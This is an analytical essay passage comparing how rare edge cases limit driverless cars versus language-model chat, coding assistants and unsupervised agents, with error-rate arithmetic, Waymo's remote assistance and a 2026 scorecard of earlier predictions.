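On unfamiliar cases, models do worse with obscure facts than with code that they can run and correct. Unsupervised work is also harder for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports much lower performance on "messier" tasks with less structure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the job could do in that time.

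Chat and driving differ most in how well they tolerate errors. As an invented example, suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar to a system and the system gets a tenth of those wrong. It then makes one such error in every 10,000 cases.

A person who sends a chatbot 20 requests a day would get a bad answer of this kind about every 500 days, and could ask again. At the same error rate, a car that meets one situation per mile would make an error every 10,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so the car would be more dangerous than human drivers if more than about 4% of its errors led to an injury.

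If both systems were a hundred times worse, the chatbot's user would get a bad answer every five days, which many people would put up with. The car would make an error every 100 miles, and no city would want it on the streets.

Asking again helps only if the user notices the mistake. Apperceptive's *LLMs, anthropocentric thinking, accuracy, and self-driving* points out that people usually show when they are unsure, whereas ChatGPT gave right and wrong answers in the same confident tone. An unnoticed mistake matters little in ideas for a birthday party, but a wrong dose of medicine could do serious harm before anyone noticed. The premise that errors are intolerable is therefore false for most chat, but it can be true for medical or legal advice.

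In supervised coding, a programmer reviews the model's work, and tests reveal many of the mistakes. Mistakes mainly waste the programmer's time. Suppose a change takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes to review, and the programmer has to throw away one of the model's changes in three and write it by hand. The average time per change is 10 + 60/3 = 30 minutes, half the time it takes without the model. A model that fails a third of the time is therefore still worth using, whereas a driverless car that failed on a third of its trips would be useless.

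Unsupervised software work is closer to driving. If an agent gets one step in 10,000 wrong, a task of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of being error-free, but a task of 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance. Tests that caught nine errors in ten would raise the longer task's chance to 90%. In *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, Gavran doubts that ordinary tests are enough. Programmers rely on a few tests because they know the kinds of mistakes people make, but an AI agent may make stranger ones.

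A software error can also be impossible to undo. The discussion under *What's Hard About Long Tails?* cites the collapse of Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software release connected a test program that generated random orders to the real market. The company was ruined in the roughly 45 minutes it took to fix the problem. Human programmers made that mistake, but an agent with permission to change such a system could make a similar one.

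Mistakes in most software are easier to contain, because a company can usually try a change on a few users and withdraw it if something breaks. Karpathy agrees that software is far easier to change than anything in the physical world. So his comparison with driving fits banking systems and personal records better than the average app.

### Whether the argument fails for cars too

Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, which suggests that the edge-case argument was wrong even about driving. Brooks disagrees in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). He writes that companies promised cars that would drive themselves, but Waymo's cars depend on customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who advise the cars, and gig workers who do things like close a door left open. Karpathy, who says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system, suspects that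 the company has moved the driver out of sight more than removed the driver.

With about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, people can't be doing much of the driving. This ratio matters because, according to *Value of the Long Tail*, a car that handles 99% of trips but still needs someone behind the wheel may be worth less than a tenth as much as a fully driverless one. Having one person look after many cars recovers the lost value, but this is hard when that person has to react quickly or know the whole situation. Waymo partly avoids the need for speed by having an uncertain car stop and wait for an answer.

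This arrangement failed during the San Francisco power cut, when too many cars needed help at once. Brooks (2026) argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that how often people have to intervene will decide whether driverless taxis make a profit.

The argument concerned only what more data and larger models could achieve, so Waymo hasn't refuted it. But if remote assistance and a limited operating domain are enough to make a useful taxi service, its conclusion matters much less than its supporters thought. Companies that sell language models can similarly add search and automatic tests, require a person to approve risky actions, or keep the model away from tasks it does badly.

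### How the predictions turned out

By late 2026, some of the three predictions had proved more accurate than others, and products based on language models had overcome the predicted limits more fully than driverless cars had.

| Prediction | Driverless cars | Language and code |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on rare cases persist | Right | Right |
| Products stay limited | Right for years, and still partly right | Wrong for chat and supervised coding, partly right for unsupervised work |
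| Progress stalls | Wrong, though progress was much slower than companies promised | Wrong |

Waymo's recalls show that its driverless cars still make errors. Language models still get obscure facts wrong, and some fail to diagnose most rare diseases, the sort of failure Marcus expected from automated doctors.

The critics were also right for a long time about the limits of driverless cars. In 2019 Musk predicted that within a year there would be a million Teslas on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. At the time, only 400 approved people could use Waymo's trial in Phoenix. In the summer of 2026 Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten major cities by the end of the year, and by September it was in 14 cities. But Waymo's cars are off the freeways again, and nobody can buy a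 car that drives itself everywhere.

Chatbots became mass products while still making many mistakes. If ChatGPT answered one in 10,000 of its 2.5 billion daily messages badly, it would give 250,000 bad answers a day, but most would waste only a minute or two of someone's time. Unsupervised work by AI agents is still limited, because even the best agent does worse than a human freelancer on most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

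The prediction of a stall was the least accurate. The best score on that index rose about sixteenfold in just over a year, and the AI winter that Brooks thought possible had not happened.

A defender of the argument could reply that these gains came from new methods as well as from more data and larger models. Language models learned to reason in writing, use tools and check their answers. In January 2026, Brooks made a related claim, that "boxing in" language models improves them more reliably than further training does. He cited coding assistants as a narrow area of real progress.

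The tests on obscure programming languages only partly support him, because tools helped strong models far more than weak ones. Even if most of the progress came from new methods, researchers found those methods within a few years. So the claim that data and size are not enough may be right, but the claim that progress would stall is wrong.

### When a long-tail argument carries over

Whether rare cases will keep a product from being useful in a new field depends on four quantities. They are a serious obstacle if

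unseen share × failure rate on new kinds × share of failures that nobody catches in time > failure rate that the field can tolerate

One reader commenting on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* described this tolerance as a rough threshold. Once failures fall below it, a product becomes valuable and attracts investment that reduces failures further. The threshold differs between fields. The same reader would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save a document, but a chatbot with a 0.1% chance of giving a bad answer would seem very good.

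The failure rate on new kinds of rare cases stays high if the cases have little in common. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* imagines a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem. The essay counts a trillion possible combinations. If the order doesn't matter, there are about 1.2 billion, still far too many to fix one at a time. But as a reader replied, a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. One fix may also work for many of them. Casado and Bornstein describe how engineers at Cloudflare, an internet security company, sorted hundreds of types of automated website visitors into six or seven groups and trained one model for each group.

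The share of failures that nobody catches in time depends on how easily people can supervise the system. *Value of the Long Tail* describes a mortgage company that could automate about 90% of the conditions for approving a loan. Most loans still needed a person, because nearly every one had something odd, such as an unfinished roof repair or an ex-spouse on the title. If each loan has ten conditions and each condition has an independent 10% chance of needing a person, only about 35% of loans go through automatically. To deal with one odd condition, the person may also need to understand the whole application, which removes much of the saving.

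An operator can reduce the share of cases its system hasn't seen before by accepting only familiar kinds, as long as it can recognise them in advance and enough customers remain. A mortgage company could offer instant approval only to applicants with one salary and an ordinary property, but a hospital's emergency department can't choose its patients this way.

Even if all of this makes a product hard to build, progress stalls only if each improvement costs so much more than the last that developers give up. A heavy tail of rare cases makes this possible for a system that learns only by memorising. A stall is less likely if developers can find what the rare cases have in common, or if the system can practise on problems whose answers it can check.

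The argument applies well to surgery. Vance estimated that, to match human surgeons, an AI performing cosmetic operations could make at most one fatal mistake in about 60 million opportunities. A human supervisor would have to follow the whole operation and be ready to step in within seconds, so one surgeon could not safely watch many patients at once. The argument is much weaker for an AI that drafts the letter a patient takes home afterwards, because a doctor can read and correct the letter first.
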